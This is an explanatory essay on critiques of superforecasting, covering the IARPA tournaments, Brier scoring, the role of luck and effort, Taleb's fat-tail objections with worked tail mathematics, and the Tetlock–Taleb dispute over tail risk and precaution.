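# Critiques of superforecasting: fat tails, short horizons and resolvable questions

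## How the tournaments worked and how superforecasters were selected

Superforecasters are people who repeatedly gave unusually accurate probabilities in forecasting tournaments that the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Participants gave probabilities for the same future events and received scores once the outcomes were known. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania who ran the winning team with Barbara Mellers, takes the results as evidence that forecasting is a skill that organisations can find, train and use. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former trader who writes about risk, objects that accuracy on yes/no questions is weak evidence about anyone's exposure to rare and very large events. Other critics accept the scores but doubt how far they generalise, since the questions were short-term, had clear answers and were hand-picked. A more basic suspicion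 is that some of the top few among thousands of forecasters scored well by chance.

### The tournament

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, sponsored the tournaments. Its programme page, *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE)*, gives the aim as more accurate, precise and timely forecasts for a broad range of events. Five university teams competed on the same questions, and each could choose how to recruit and train its forecasters and combine their forecasts. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reports that Tetlock and Mellers's team, the Good Judgment Project, gathered over a million forecasts from thousands of volunteers.

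The volunteers came through professional societies, research centres, alumni associations and science blogs, and were not representative of the public. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) report in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* that 2,246 people started the first year. Entrants needed at least a bachelor's degree and had to complete about two hours of psychological and political tests, and 83% of them were men. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) found in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* that the regular participants scored about as well as MIT students on a short test of reflective reasoning. For the first season, the project paid $150 to anyone who forecast on at least 25 questions, regardless of accuracy.

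A typical question asked whether Silvio Berlusconi would resign, lose a vote or otherwise leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012. Participants entered a number from 0% to 100% and could revise it as often as they wished until the question closed. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average, with a range of 2 to 418 days. Scores were averaged over the days a question was open, so being right early improved a participant's score, and failing to update a forecast could keep making it worse.

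The project also ran experiments in which it randomly assigned volunteers to work alone, to see the crowd's forecasts, to work in teams or to trade in a prediction market, some with a 45-minute training module and some without. At the end of the first year it took the five best performers from each of the twelve resulting groups, named these 60 people superforecasters, and put them into five teams of twelve. It selected roughly the top 2% this way each year. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) advise anyone with the resources to follow a similar procedure, starting with thousands of forecasters, asking 100 or more questions that resolve within six to nine months, and keeping the best 2%. The 2% cut-off is a convention. A superforecaster who contributed to the online discussion *Are “superforecasters” a real phenomenon?* defends the group's record but doubts that ability changes sharply at that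 point.

### Scoring

The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. Someone who says 90% scores (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0 − 0.9)² = 0.81 if it does not. IARPA's version added the same squared gap for the opposite outcome, which doubles these scores to 0.02 and 1.62 and makes 2 the worst possible score. The tournament results below use the doubled scale, and the algebra uses the simpler one.

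The Brier score is a proper scoring rule: forecasters do best, on average, by stating their true probability. The statistician David Aldous sets out the short proof in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019). If the true probability is p and the forecaster says q, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first term on the right is the event's uncertainty, which no forecaster can reduce. The second is the forecaster's error, which is zero only when q equals p. If an event's true chance is 70%, a forecaster who reports 70% receives an average penalty of 0.21, while one who exaggerates to 90% receives 0.25.

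Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies. Events that a calibrated forecaster puts at 30% happen about 30% of the time. A forecaster can be well calibrated but uninformative, for instance by giving every question the long-run average. Researchers therefore also measure resolution, which is how well forecasters give high probabilities to events that happen and low probabilities to those that don't. Superforecasters did better on both, and Mellers and colleagues attribute much of their lead to resolution. Calibration in the wider pool was worst at the very top of the scale. When people said 100% soon after a question opened, they were right only about 70% of the time.

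IARPA chose the questions, and its question writers aimed for events they judged in advance to be between 10% and 90% likely. *False Dichotomy Alert*, a reply to Taleb by Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, explains that the purpose was to measure differences between people. Asking whether the stock market will rise tomorrow would not separate good forecasters from bad, because virtually nobody can improve on a guess, and neither would asking whether a nuclear war will kill 100 million people tomorrow, because virtually everybody will be right. Errors on very improbable events also barely affect scores under the formula above. Calling a 40% event 60% worsens the score by 0.04 on average, while calling a one-in-a-thousand event one in a hundred, a tenfold error, worsens it by less than 0.0001. The selection rule makes sense for a contest, but it means the tournaments provide little evidence about forecasts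 of very improbable events, which are the ones that concern Taleb.

### Results, rival by rival

Tetlock, Lu and Mellers put the project's average scores on 400-plus questions at 25% to 70% lower than those of its rivals. That range lumps together three different opponents. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, collects the separate figures from Tetlock's book *Superforecasting* and from a seminar:

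| Rival | Good Judgment Project's lead |
|---|---|
| Official control group | 60% in the first year, 78% in the second |
| Other university teams | 30% to 70% |
| Prediction market of intelligence analysts | 25% to 30% |

So the bottom of the range refers to the analysts and the top to the university teams. The 78% falls outside it, presumably because the range describes averages over four years. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014), an earlier summary, gives 60% over the control group and 40% over the other teams.

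All of these leads are for the project's combined forecast, not for superforecasters over other people. The project's best formulas gave more weight to forecasters with good records and to recent forecasts, then pushed the combined probability closer to 0 or 1. Tetlock and colleagues attribute a gain of about 35% to this statistical work, compared with roughly 10% each for recruiting better forecasters, training them and having them collaborate.

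*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022), a review of the evidence, traces the popular claim that superforecasters beat professional analysts with classified information by 30% to a study of 139 questions. The study compared the analysts' internal prediction market with one of the project's formulas for combining forecasts, which drew on regular forecasters as well as superforecasters. The researchers singled out this formula after seeing the results, although several others did almost as well. The plain average of the project's forecasters did notably worse than the analysts, and the project's own prediction market did about as well as the analysts. *Too soon to tell* (2019), a commentary on the analysts' market, describes its participants as a small, self-selected group who may have been better than most of their profession at this kind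 of task. The study is decent evidence for the project's way of combining forecasts, but it did not test superforecasters alone against analysts.

The superforecasters' lead is clearest against the project's other volunteers. In the second year, on questions open for at least a month, their first-week forecasts had an average score of 0.25, compared with 0.40 for trained forecasters in ordinary teams and 0.46 for untrained people working alone. In the last week, the average scores were 0.07, 0.16 and 0.26.

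### How much selection explains

Chance events can decide the outcome of a single question. In September 2011, forecasters were asked whether a confrontation in the South or East China Sea would kill at least one civilian by the end of the year. The wording was broad enough to cover a clash involving government forces. The best forecasters started at about 20%, the usual rate for such events, and sensibly lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams had an average score of 1.44 on the question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained individuals.

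With enough contestants, accidents like this can decide who wins. Aldous simulated a tournament in which 300 people answered 100 questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 5% to 95%. Each contestant missed the true probability by a fixed amount, upward or downward at random, ranging from zero for the best to 30 percentage points for the worst. In one-on-one comparisons, a contestant whose errors were five points smaller than another's won about three times in four. But in the full field, the winner was most likely to be someone ranked around 100th in true accuracy, and the very best forecasters never won.

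This happens because near-perfect forecasters all give nearly the same numbers and get nearly the same score. Slightly worse forecasters scatter around the truth, and among so many, a few happen to err in the direction events take. Suppose that 100 events each have a true chance of 50%. A perfect forecaster's scores add up to exactly 25. Someone who says 40% or 60% at random has an expected total of 26, with a standard deviation of about 1, and has roughly a 15% chance of scoring below 25 and beating the perfect forecaster.

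It is less clear how far this applies to the real tournament. The most striking version of the paradox assumes that some contestants are almost perfect. When Aldous gave everyone larger errors, from 15 to 45 points, better forecasters won more often, though still less reliably than one might guess. The model also assumes that contestants' errors are independent, which Aldous regards as its more serious flaw, since real forecasters read the same news and tend to be wrong in the same direction. Somebody who ranks 100th out of 300 is also still in the top third. The paradox therefore gives good reason to doubt that a season's champion is the best forecaster, but much less reason to doubt that the top 60 are better than average.

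Mellers and colleagues found that the superforecasters as a group did not regress to the mean in their second year, and *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that the group maintained its performance for two years in a row. Some of the experts whom the project consulted had expected a drop towards the average, which should have happened if the first-year scores had been mostly luck. Individuals were less steady. Kokotajlo, citing Tetlock's book, reports that about 70% kept the title from one year to the next, and that all forecasters' results in successive years had a correlation of 0.65. On that correlation alone, someone who was two standard deviations better than average in one year should be only about 1.3 standard deviations better in the next.

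Both findings can be true, because the project changed the superforecasters' circumstances when it selected them. It gave each of them a flattering title and eleven strong teammates, and the resulting improvement may have hidden any decline in their performance. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledged in 2014 that they did not know how the group would have done without the title.

Better evidence on luck comes from forecasters who never joined the elite teams. Mellers, Stone and colleagues ranked 743 regular participants after the first 25 questions closed, then followed the best 100 and the worst 100 through the remaining questions. The two groups stayed more than half a standard deviation apart for two years. Some of that gap is probably due to the experiment, since people with training or teammates would have been more common among the early leaders, but luck alone is still an unlikely explanation.

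Effort is a more serious alternative to talent as an explanation for the superforecasters' results. In the second year they made 7.8 forecasts per question, while members of ordinary teams made 1.6. The superforecaster in the online discussion thinks this accounts for a good deal of the difference in accuracy. Many weaker performers stopped updating and their forecasts went stale, while the keenest participants sometimes updated after an event was effectively settled but before the question closed. Stale forecasts can't explain the whole difference, because the superforecasters' first-week forecasts, made before staleness had much time to matter, were already almost 40% better than those of trained ordinary teams. But hours spent reading the news may well explain part of that early lead too. This hardly matters to an agency that wants good forecasts, though it matters more for the idea that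 superforecasters are a special kind of person.

*Incentive Problems With Current Forecasting Competitions*, a critique of public forecasting platforms, points out that people who want a low Brier score have a reason to avoid hard questions. Even a perfect forecaster, who always gives the true probability p, expects a one-sided score of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for a coin flip and 0.09 for an event with a true chance of 10% or 90%. Someone whose average is 0.09 can therefore expect to worsen it by answering any question whose true probability lies between 10% and 90%, even if they know that probability exactly. IARPA's question writers were aiming for this same range.

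The tournament's designers anticipated that forecasters might try to improve their scores by skipping hard questions. A participant who left a question unanswered received the average score of the others in the same experimental condition, so skipping a hard question meant taking the group's poor score on it. This gave participants a reason to answer whenever they knew more than their peers. For their analyses, Mellers and colleagues dropped these averages and compared each forecaster with everyone else who had answered the same question, which removes most of the benefit of picking easy ones. Superforecasters did not get ahead by skipping questions either, since they answered 95 of the second year's 114 questions on average, while ordinary team members answered 61.

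Under relative scoring, forecasters can still gain an advantage by choosing questions on which others are badly wrong and by forecasting late, when the answer is easier to see. In *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021) addressed both problems using data from a later IARPA tournament and models that adjust for question difficulty and forecast timing. Past accuracy still predicted future accuracy, and once enough questions had closed, it did so better than the psychological tests forecasters had taken at the start.

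## Taleb's case: a good probability forecast can miss the exposure

Taleb's objection would stand even if superforecasters' accuracy came entirely from skill. It is about how useful an accurate probability is to someone whose possible gains and losses differ in size. In *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (2020), Taleb retells a story from his book *Fooled by Randomness*. A trader tells a manager that the market will rise, but the manager then discovers that the trader has bet on a fall. The bet is consistent with the forecast if, for example, the market has an 80% chance of rising by 1% and a 20% chance of falling by 10%. It will probably rise, but its average change is a loss of 1.2%.

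### Yes/no forecasts and open-ended exposures

Taleb made this argument with Tetlock before using it against him. In the working paper *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure*, Taleb and Tetlock (2013) separate yes/no predictions, or "binaries", from exposures that vary in size. They call the second kind "vanilla", after the option traders' word for a standard contract. An election result is binary, while a company's profit or a war's death toll is vanilla.

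Their main historical example, which Hedge Fund Alpha's *Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* reproduces, is the First World War. A few observers in the early twentieth century saw that Europe's great powers might go to war, but virtually nobody foresaw that it would kill 20 million people. Someone who gave war a 90% chance would have earned an excellent score without foreseeing its scale.

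Track records also become informative at very different speeds for the two kinds of forecast. Taleb's *Separating the Verbalistic from the Mathematical in Risk and Decisions*, which shares much of its text with the 2013 paper, illustrates this with the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with tails so fat that it has no average. The mean of a million Cauchy draws varies as much as a single draw. Yet the share of draws above zero quickly settles near one half, with a typical error of half a percentage point after 10,000 draws. So we can learn something about a forecaster from a few hundred yes/no questions, but perhaps almost nothing from the same number of open-ended bets.

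Taleb grants that people can become good at binary predictions over short periods with fast feedback, such as those about elections and sports. He objects that people who are good at these predictions, or who rely on those who are, come to think they have also dealt with the exposure. His favourite example is Morgan Stanley, which in 2007 set out to protect itself against a property "collapse". Its positions gained from a mild decline but lost heavily from a deep one, so the bank lost $10 billion even though it had correctly predicted a crisis.

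### The mathematics of the tail

Let P_K be the exceedance probability, the chance that a death toll is larger than some threshold K. Let G_K be the tail expectation, the part of the average toll that comes from outcomes above K. Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, connect the two with an identity:

G_K = K·P_K + ∫ P_x dx, with the integral running from K upward.

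The first term is what the tail expectation would be if every toll above K were counted as exactly K. The integral adds the deaths beyond K, each weighted by the probability that the toll reaches it.

Under thin tails the excess hardly matters, and the ratio G_K/(K·P_K) approaches 1 as the threshold rises. For a normal distribution it is about 1.14 at the threshold that outcomes pass 1% of the time, and 1.06 at the threshold they pass 0.01% of the time. Fat tails behave differently. Under a power law, P_x = P_K·(K/x)^α, where α is the tail index. At α = 3, a tenfold larger disaster is a thousandth as likely; at α = 1, it is a tenth as likely. For α above 1 the integral comes to K·P_K/(α − 1), so

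G_K/(K·P_K) = α/(α − 1),

however high the threshold. At α = 1 or below, the integral is infinite.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that a disaster next year kills more than 1,000 people. K·P_K is then 10 deaths, and the rest depends on α:

| Tail index α | Tail expectation G_K | Chance of over 10,000 deaths | Chance of over 1 million deaths | Share of G_K from disasters over 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
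| 3 | 15 deaths | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 billion | 0.0001% |
| 1.16 | 72.5 deaths | 1 in 1,400 | 1 in 300,000 | 33% |
| 1.05 | 210 deaths | 1 in 1,100 | 1 in 140,000 | 71% |

A forecaster who says 1% has the same expected Brier score in every row, although the exposure in the last row is fourteen times that in the first. The middle row's tail index, 1.16, is that of the familiar "80/20" pattern, in which 20% of the people own 80% of the land.

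The constant ratio is also why Taleb says that "events" have no fixed size. At α = 1.16, wars that kill more than 1,000 people kill 7,250 on average, and wars that kill more than a million kill 7.25 million on average. The average stays several times the threshold however high the threshold is, so a forecast of "war" or "collapse" doesn't specify how large the event will be.

Probability and exposure can even move in opposite directions. Taleb shows this with a log-normal distribution, one whose logarithm follows a bell curve, and compares it to venture capital. If projects have an average payoff of $1 million and the standard deviation of the logarithm is 1, a project has a 31% chance of beating the average, and those that do account for about $690,000 of the $1 million average. If the standard deviation is 3, the chance falls to 7% and the contribution rises to about $930,000. An investor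 who ranked the two kinds of project by their chance of beating the average would rank the kind with the larger upside lower.

Another of Taleb's examples is based on XIV, an investment product that profited from calm markets and collapsed in February 2018. In his simplified version, a fund earns 1 − x² each day, where x is the size of that day's market move, and it forecasts that the average move will be below 1. In one week the moves are 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0. In another they are six zeros and a 5. The average is 0.71 in both weeks, so the forecast is correct each time, but the fund makes 2 in the first week and loses 18 in the second. The squaring causes the difference, since a fund that earned 1 − x would have made 2 in both weeks. The example therefore shows the danger of combining occasional large moves with losses that grow faster than the moves.

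In 2023, Taleb and colleagues argued, in what they present as a new result, that a small error in a probability can correspond to a very large error in size. Under a power law, the size of a disaster with probability P is proportional to P^(−1/α), so a tenfold error in the probability changes the size by a factor of about 2 at α = 3, 7 at α = 1.16 and 41 at α = 0.62. They then treat the probability itself as uncertain and give it a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with parameters a and b. The average implied size is then infinite unless α is greater than 1/a.

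This is more alarming the less the forecaster knows. With a = b = 1, every probability from 0% to 100% is equally plausible, and the average is infinite for any α up to 1. If the forecaster's estimate is centred on 1%, give or take about 0.4 percentage points, then a = 5 and the average is finite for any α above 0.2. The average becomes infinite when probabilities very close to zero get real weight. Even when it is finite, a low α still multiplies errors, and a factor of 41 is a serious problem in practice.

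### Pandemics and wars

Epidemic death tolls can have fat tails because epidemics grow by multiplication. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, point out that if growth rates follow an exponential distribution, which has a fairly thin tail, death tolls follow a power law. Modest errors in the estimated growth rate therefore become huge errors in the predicted toll.

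In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, Cirillo and Taleb (2020) estimated the tail of the distribution of death tolls from 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. The median toll is 76,000 and the mean is 4.9 million, with the Black Death accounting for nearly 40% of all the deaths. They fitted a curve to the 25 epidemics with more than about 200,000 deaths and obtained a tail index of about 0.62, which, taken literally, implies an infinite mean.

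No epidemic can kill more people than are alive, so the true average must be finite. Cirillo and Taleb account for this limit by stretching the scale so that the world's population sits at infinity, fitting the tail there, and converting back. For epidemics above the 200,000 threshold, they get a "shadow mean" of 20.1 million deaths, compared with 13.9 million in the raw data. The population limit therefore makes the average finite but not easy to estimate. It also undercuts the claim in the 2023 reply that forecasts of tail events in war are "not compatible with probability theory", since the chance of a war that kills over ten million people is well defined at any α.

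The estimate of α is imprecise. The range within two standard errors runs from about 0.4 to 1.7, and values above 1 give a finite mean even without the population limit. Cirillo and Taleb concede in a footnote that more data could produce a finite mean, but argue that the sample mean would remain unreliable. Their estimate of α stayed below 1 when they randomly altered each death toll by up to 20%, and when they separately deleted up to seven epidemics at a time.

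These checks can't correct for epidemics missing from the record. Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, notes that the list has only the Black Death between 735 and 1485, and that resampling an incomplete list does not remove its bias. Reanalysing the same 72 events, Corral found that a log-normal distribution, which has a finite mean, fits as well as a power law. Samples simulated from the log-normal looked just like the real data on the tests Cirillo and Taleb had used.

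This is a fair criticism of the claim that a power law has been proven, but it gives risk managers little comfort, because over the range that matters the finite-mean log-normal is nearly as extreme as the infinite-mean power law. With Corral's fitted values, the log-normal's mean is about 26 million deaths per epidemic, five times the average in the data, and more than half of that mean comes from impossible epidemics that kill more people than the world contains.

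Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, applied the same method to 565 conflicts since AD 1 with more than 3,000 casualties. The mean again looked infinite, and after allowing for the population limit they estimated that it was at least 1.5 times the sample mean. The data are poor. The usual figure for China's An Lushan rebellion in the eighth century is 13 million dead, which they say could be ten times too high, and historians combine separate campaigns into single events such as the Mongol invasions. Cirillo and Taleb report that their results would hold even if a third of the data were removed.

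The epidemiologist John Ioannidis objected to acting on such fears. In March 2020 he warned that governments were responding to COVID-19 without reliable data. He and his colleagues later said the early forecasts of exponential growth had failed, and blamed poor data, wrong assumptions and group-think, among other causes. *The system-wide effects of dispatch, response and operational performance*, a study of emergency services, quotes their full list. They also calculated that in 17 of 24 badly hit places, the daily risk of death from COVID-19 for people under 65 matched that of driving between 13 and 101 miles a day.

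Taleb and colleagues answer that car accidents are not contagious, whereas a contagious disease can pose a small risk to each individual and a large risk to the population as a whole. They agree that the point forecasts were bad, but say this is to be expected under fat tails, where the mean of an "80/20" variable needs about 10¹⁴ observations to become as reliable as the mean of 30 observations from a normal distribution. They still disagree with Ioannidis about what to do when the data are poor. Ioannidis wanted better data before drastic measures, whereas Taleb thinks ignorance is a reason to act early, while containment is inexpensive. His argument is strongest for contagious threats that early action can stop, but deciding how drastic the action should be also requires some estimate of the losses from acting and from waiting.

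### What Taleb would do instead

Taleb's first recommendation is extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that estimates the largest outcomes from past extremes. The method sets a high threshold, discards the cases below it, and fits a standard curve to the sizes of those above it. The Dutch use it to decide how high to build their dykes, because they can't work that out from the average sea level.

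His second recommendation is to worry less about forecasts and more about the exposure. "Risk management is about changing the payoff function," he writes. In the seven-day example, a contract that capped any day's loss at 3 would, without a better forecast, have turned the loss of 18 into a profit of 3, before the cost of the contract.

Exceedance probabilities are still among the main outputs of extreme value theory, and an engineer who chooses a dyke's height is choosing an acceptable P_K. On Cirillo and Taleb's fitted curve, about 7% of epidemics with over 1,000 deaths would kill more than 10 million people, which matches the historical list. About 0.4% would kill more than a billion, which no epidemic has done. Changing their shape estimate by one standard error, with the scale held fixed, lowers the 0.4% to 0.06% or raises it to 1%. The theory's assumptions are explicit, which is an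 advantage over unaided judgement, but its probabilities in the far tail are also very uncertain.

### How much a probability reveals

The table above establishes Taleb's central point, that the probability at one threshold cannot determine the tail expectation. Taleb and colleagues go further and say that being good at predicting P_K "provides no information on" G_K, because a bet on one cannot hedge the other. But a measurement can be informative without being a perfect hedge, just as a person's height is informative about their weight.

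If α is known and above 1, G_K is P_K multiplied by a constant, so doubling the probability doubles the tail expectation. Taleb's most dramatic calculation depends on changing α as well. He raises an event's probability from 2% to 4% by lowering α from about 1.23 to 1.01, and finds that the expected payoff grows 37-fold. With α unchanged, the expected payoff would only have doubled. So P_K is informative to the extent that other information determines the shape of the tail, and close to useless without such information.

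The identity builds G_K entirely out of probabilities, so a tournament could also estimate the shape by asking how likely deaths are to exceed 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and so on. Taleb anticipates this and replies in a footnote that copying an open-ended payoff would take infinitely many bets. But a payoff based on deaths is not open-ended, because deaths cannot exceed the population. Correct probabilities at 23 thresholds, doubling from 1,000 to over 4 billion, would fix the tail expectation to within a factor of two.

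Tournaments can't easily check whether such a forecast is correct. In the table, a question about 10,000 deaths would help distinguish α = 3 from the other two rows, but it would barely separate 1.16 from 1.05. The chances in those two rows are 0.07% and 0.09%, and confusing them would worsen a Brier score by less than one ten-millionth, even though the tail expectations differ threefold. At α = 1.16, a third of the tail expectation comes from disasters with a 1-in-300,000 chance, and no tournament will see enough of those to score forecasters on them.

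Recent work shows that the approach is useful at short horizons. Traders on Kalshi, a US exchange for contracts on future events, can bet on whether inflation will exceed each of several thresholds. *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs* (2026) sorts the market's probabilities of inflation above 0.4% into thirds, using prices one hour before each official release. Inflation exceeded 0.4% in 7.7% of cases in the lowest third, 12.0% in the middle and 57.7% in the highest. Some of the high probabilities came when the market's average forecast was almost the same as economists' consensus, so the extra thresholds added information. But forecasting an outcome this common an hour ahead is very different from forecasting a pandemic.

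Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, provide the most direct evidence that a single threshold can mislead. They had language models forecast quantities such as epidemic cases and the treasuries of empires in a simulated strategy game, then scored the forecasts with the Brier score and with a measure that adds up Brier scores across every possible threshold. On the game's longest forecasts, more capable models did better on yes/no questions (a rank correlation of 0.45 with capability) and worse on the full range of outcomes (−0.42). The stronger models had extrapolated growth that later ended, so their high-end estimates were far too high. This supports Taleb's warning that a good record on binary questions can lead to the wrong conclusion. The test covers language models rather than people, and estimates up to the 90th percentile rather than true extremes. The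 result is also an argument for better scoring, which a tournament could adopt.

Even with better scoring, comparing tail forecasts requires enough extreme outcomes. Coelho (2026), in *Comparing tail forecasts*, proves that when two forecasters give different tail estimates, the gap between their scores is known in advance except when an outcome lands beyond one of the estimates. The real sample size is therefore the number of such outcomes, which is about six in a year of daily market forecasts at the 97.5% level. With so few, a standard statistical test tends to favour whichever forecaster gave the less cautious estimate, even when that forecaster is worse.

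Coelho also finds an asymmetry in forecasts of expected shortfall, the average loss on days beyond the threshold (roughly G_K divided by P_K). Data alone can show that the less cautious of two forecasts is worse, but showing that it is better also requires an assumption about the shape of the tail. This limits what a tournament could prove about anyone's skill at forecasting extremes, and the same limit applies to a statistician who fits a curve to 25 epidemics.

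## Tetlock's defence and the dispute with Taleb

Tetlock accepts that scores on yes/no questions are weak evidence of skill at forecasting extremes. But he disagrees with Taleb about whether better probabilities for ordinary events are still worth having, and whether anyone can prepare for catastrophes without judging how likely they are. The two were once friends and tried to work out a common position.

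### From collaboration to "masquerade"

In *The Black Swan* (2007), a book about rare events with huge effects, Taleb praised Tetlock's earlier tournaments, which had shown that political experts were poorly calibrated. Tetlock and colleagues ask why the same kind of score can't show that some people are well calibrated. Taleb could reply, without contradicting himself, that people who fail at yes/no questions probably can't manage the harder task of judging how large events will be, but people who succeed at them may still judge size badly.

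Tetlock and Taleb's June 2013 working paper on yes/no predictions and open-ended exposures never led to a synthesis, and Tetlock later called it "just two position papers rolled into one". Tetlock had also invited Taleb to help IARPA design forecasting exercises sensitive to tail risk, but Taleb refused. Over the years Tetlock has blamed the split on Taleb's manner on Twitter, his unwillingness to put probabilities on tail risks, and a disagreement about how investors should protect themselves against crashes. Taleb explained in a footnote to a 2023 reply, written with colleagues, that he stayed out because yes/no forecasts do not complement the study of tails when variables are fat-tailed.

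Tetlock and Taleb disagree about what their joint paper says. Tetlock cites it as recognising that the two programmes are complementary, while Taleb reads it as saying "the exact opposite". In the abstract, they warn that hedging open-ended exposures with binary bets "can be disastrous". That warning fits either reading, because a poor hedge can still be informative. How much a yes/no forecast reveals depends on what else is known about the tail's shape, so neither reading holds in every case.

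Most of the public exchanges that followed were insults, but a few had substance. In August 2016 Taleb criticised the election site FiveThirtyEight because its probability of a Trump victory had dropped from 55% to 20% in ten days, which he thought too unstable to be a probability. A forecaster who expects that much news should indeed start closer to 50%. Tetlock agreed that the swings were worrying, but replied that Taleb's own formula was a "big Brier score loser". One swing doesn't prove much either way, because a coherent forecast that starts at 55% can fall to 20% at some point before the election up to 56% of the time.

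In April 2019 Tetlock told Taleb to publish a serious critique in a good journal and promised to respond. Taleb made his critique the next year, as a side remark in his argument with Ioannidis about COVID-19. In a June commentary, Taleb (2020) referred to the "superforecasters" masquerade and called exceedance probabilities uninformative "for risk (or any practical purpose)". In a longer July paper, Taleb and colleagues narrowed this to "essentially useless for risk management purposes". They added in a footnote that anyone who assesses tails through "sports-like" tournaments, instead of extreme value theory, "violates elementary probability theory". The *International Journal of Forecasting* published the paper in 2022, and Tetlock, Lu and Mellers answered it that year.

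### What the tournaments were for

Tetlock and colleagues first reply that the tournaments were not designed to measure tail risk. IARPA wanted analysts to give better answers to questions that would resolve soon, so that the analysts could learn quickly from their mistakes. Tetlock and colleagues compare Taleb to someone who dismisses a 30% improvement in eyesight because people still can't spot predators miles away.

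They also read "masquerade" as a possible accusation of fraud. They reply that IARPA ensured impartial scoring and archived the data for public inspection, and that at least ten peer-reviewed journals have published the research. This is a good answer to a charge of fraud, but Taleb objects to what people infer from the results, and the number of publications has no bearing on that.

A more relevant argument is that small events can give early warning of large ones. A naval skirmish in the South China Sea matters more if it makes a war between China and the United States more likely. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, proposed using clusters of short-term questions as warning signs and updating them every year. This is a sensible way to connect the two programmes, but a forecaster could earn a good Brier score on the skirmish without understanding how a skirmish could lead to war.

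### Alarms and thresholds

Tetlock and colleagues then turn to signal detection theory, which separates two things a warning system has to get right. Discrimination is how well forecasters tell real threats from harmless ones, and the threshold is how much evidence it takes to raise the alarm. Forecasters supply the discrimination, and policymakers choose the threshold according to how much they fear a miss compared with a false alarm.

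In the theory's standard model, real and harmless cases both produce evidence of varying strength, which follows two overlapping bell curves. The further apart the curves are, the easier it is to tell the cases apart. Tetlock and colleagues put the gap at one standard deviation for superforecasters and half a standard deviation for regular forecasters. They describe both values as rough approximations and the resulting curves as hypothetical:

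| Share of real threats caught | Superforecasters: harmless cases that trigger an alarm | Regular forecasters: harmless cases that trigger an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 31% |
| 84% | 50% | 67% |
| 99% | 90% | 96% |

Better discrimination helps in every row of the table, whatever the policymaker's threshold. Taleb's advice amounts to moving down the table and accepting many false alarms to miss very little. On these curves, however, skill reduces false alarms least at the bottom, where the people who follow his advice most strictly would be.

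The table also doesn't show the effect of rarity. Suppose 300 out of 1,000 possible threats are real. At the 50% setting, superforecasters raise about 0.75 false alarms for every real threat they catch, and regular forecasters about 1.4. If only one of the 1,000 is real, the figures become 320 and 620. Halving the false alarms is still useful, but a government that receives 320 of them for each correct warning may well stop listening. These figures also assume that the curves keep their shape for rare events, which nobody has tested. Tetlock and colleagues recognise that the usual measure of discrimination becomes unstable in fat-tailed domains, and mention newer indices designed for rare events.

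Taleb and colleagues object that the language of "false positives" suits medicine but not insurance, where the whole distribution of losses matters. This is fair, since the table counts an outbreak that kills a thousand people and one that kills ten million as one miss each. Their 2020 paper had gone further, arguing that under very fat tails, estimates of an alarm system's hits and false alarms would be misleading. That argument is less convincing for an alarm about a clearly defined event, because whether the alarm came before the event is a yes/no question, which Taleb elsewhere treats as easy to measure. Such an alarm is still difficult to evaluate because there are so few events to count.

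### Precaution and priorities

Taleb favours precaution over forecasting such threats. When a threat can multiply and endanger a whole society, he wants "evidence of no harm" before an activity continues, rather than waiting for evidence of harm to stop it. He argues that uncertainty makes this decision easier, just as a passenger who doubts the pilot's skill gets off the plane. In the July 2020 paper, he and his co-authors restrict this rule to systemic risks that grow by multiplication, because "there are frivolous risk claims" as well as serious ones.

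Tetlock answered an earlier version of this argument in chapter 11 of *Superforecasting* (2015), "Are They Really So Super?". He later summarized the chapter as arguing that society can't make itself "antifragile" (Taleb's word for things that gain from shocks) against every possible threat, so it must set priorities, which requires probabilities. Simple arithmetic supports him, since if protection against each threat cost 2% of national income, fifty threats would use up all of it.

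He also rejects the sharp line between black swans and other events. In the Edge class, he pointed out that the "black swans" in a US intelligence report on the world in 2030, including pandemics, nuclear terrorism and cyberattacks, were all familiar worries. He prefers to speak of swans in shades of grey, some of which give warning signs. He places COVID-19 closer to white than to black, since textbooks had warned of such a pandemic for about 20 years.

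By 2022 Tetlock and colleagues were arguing that people who refuse to state probabilities still use them, because they have to decide which disaster stories to ignore. Otherwise, they said, anyone who can imagine a catastrophe could veto any technology, from genetically modified crops to the Large Hadron Collider. Tetlock had already noted in 2018 that a headline reporting Taleb's view that tail risks were "much worse now than in 2007" implied an ability to rank probabilities.

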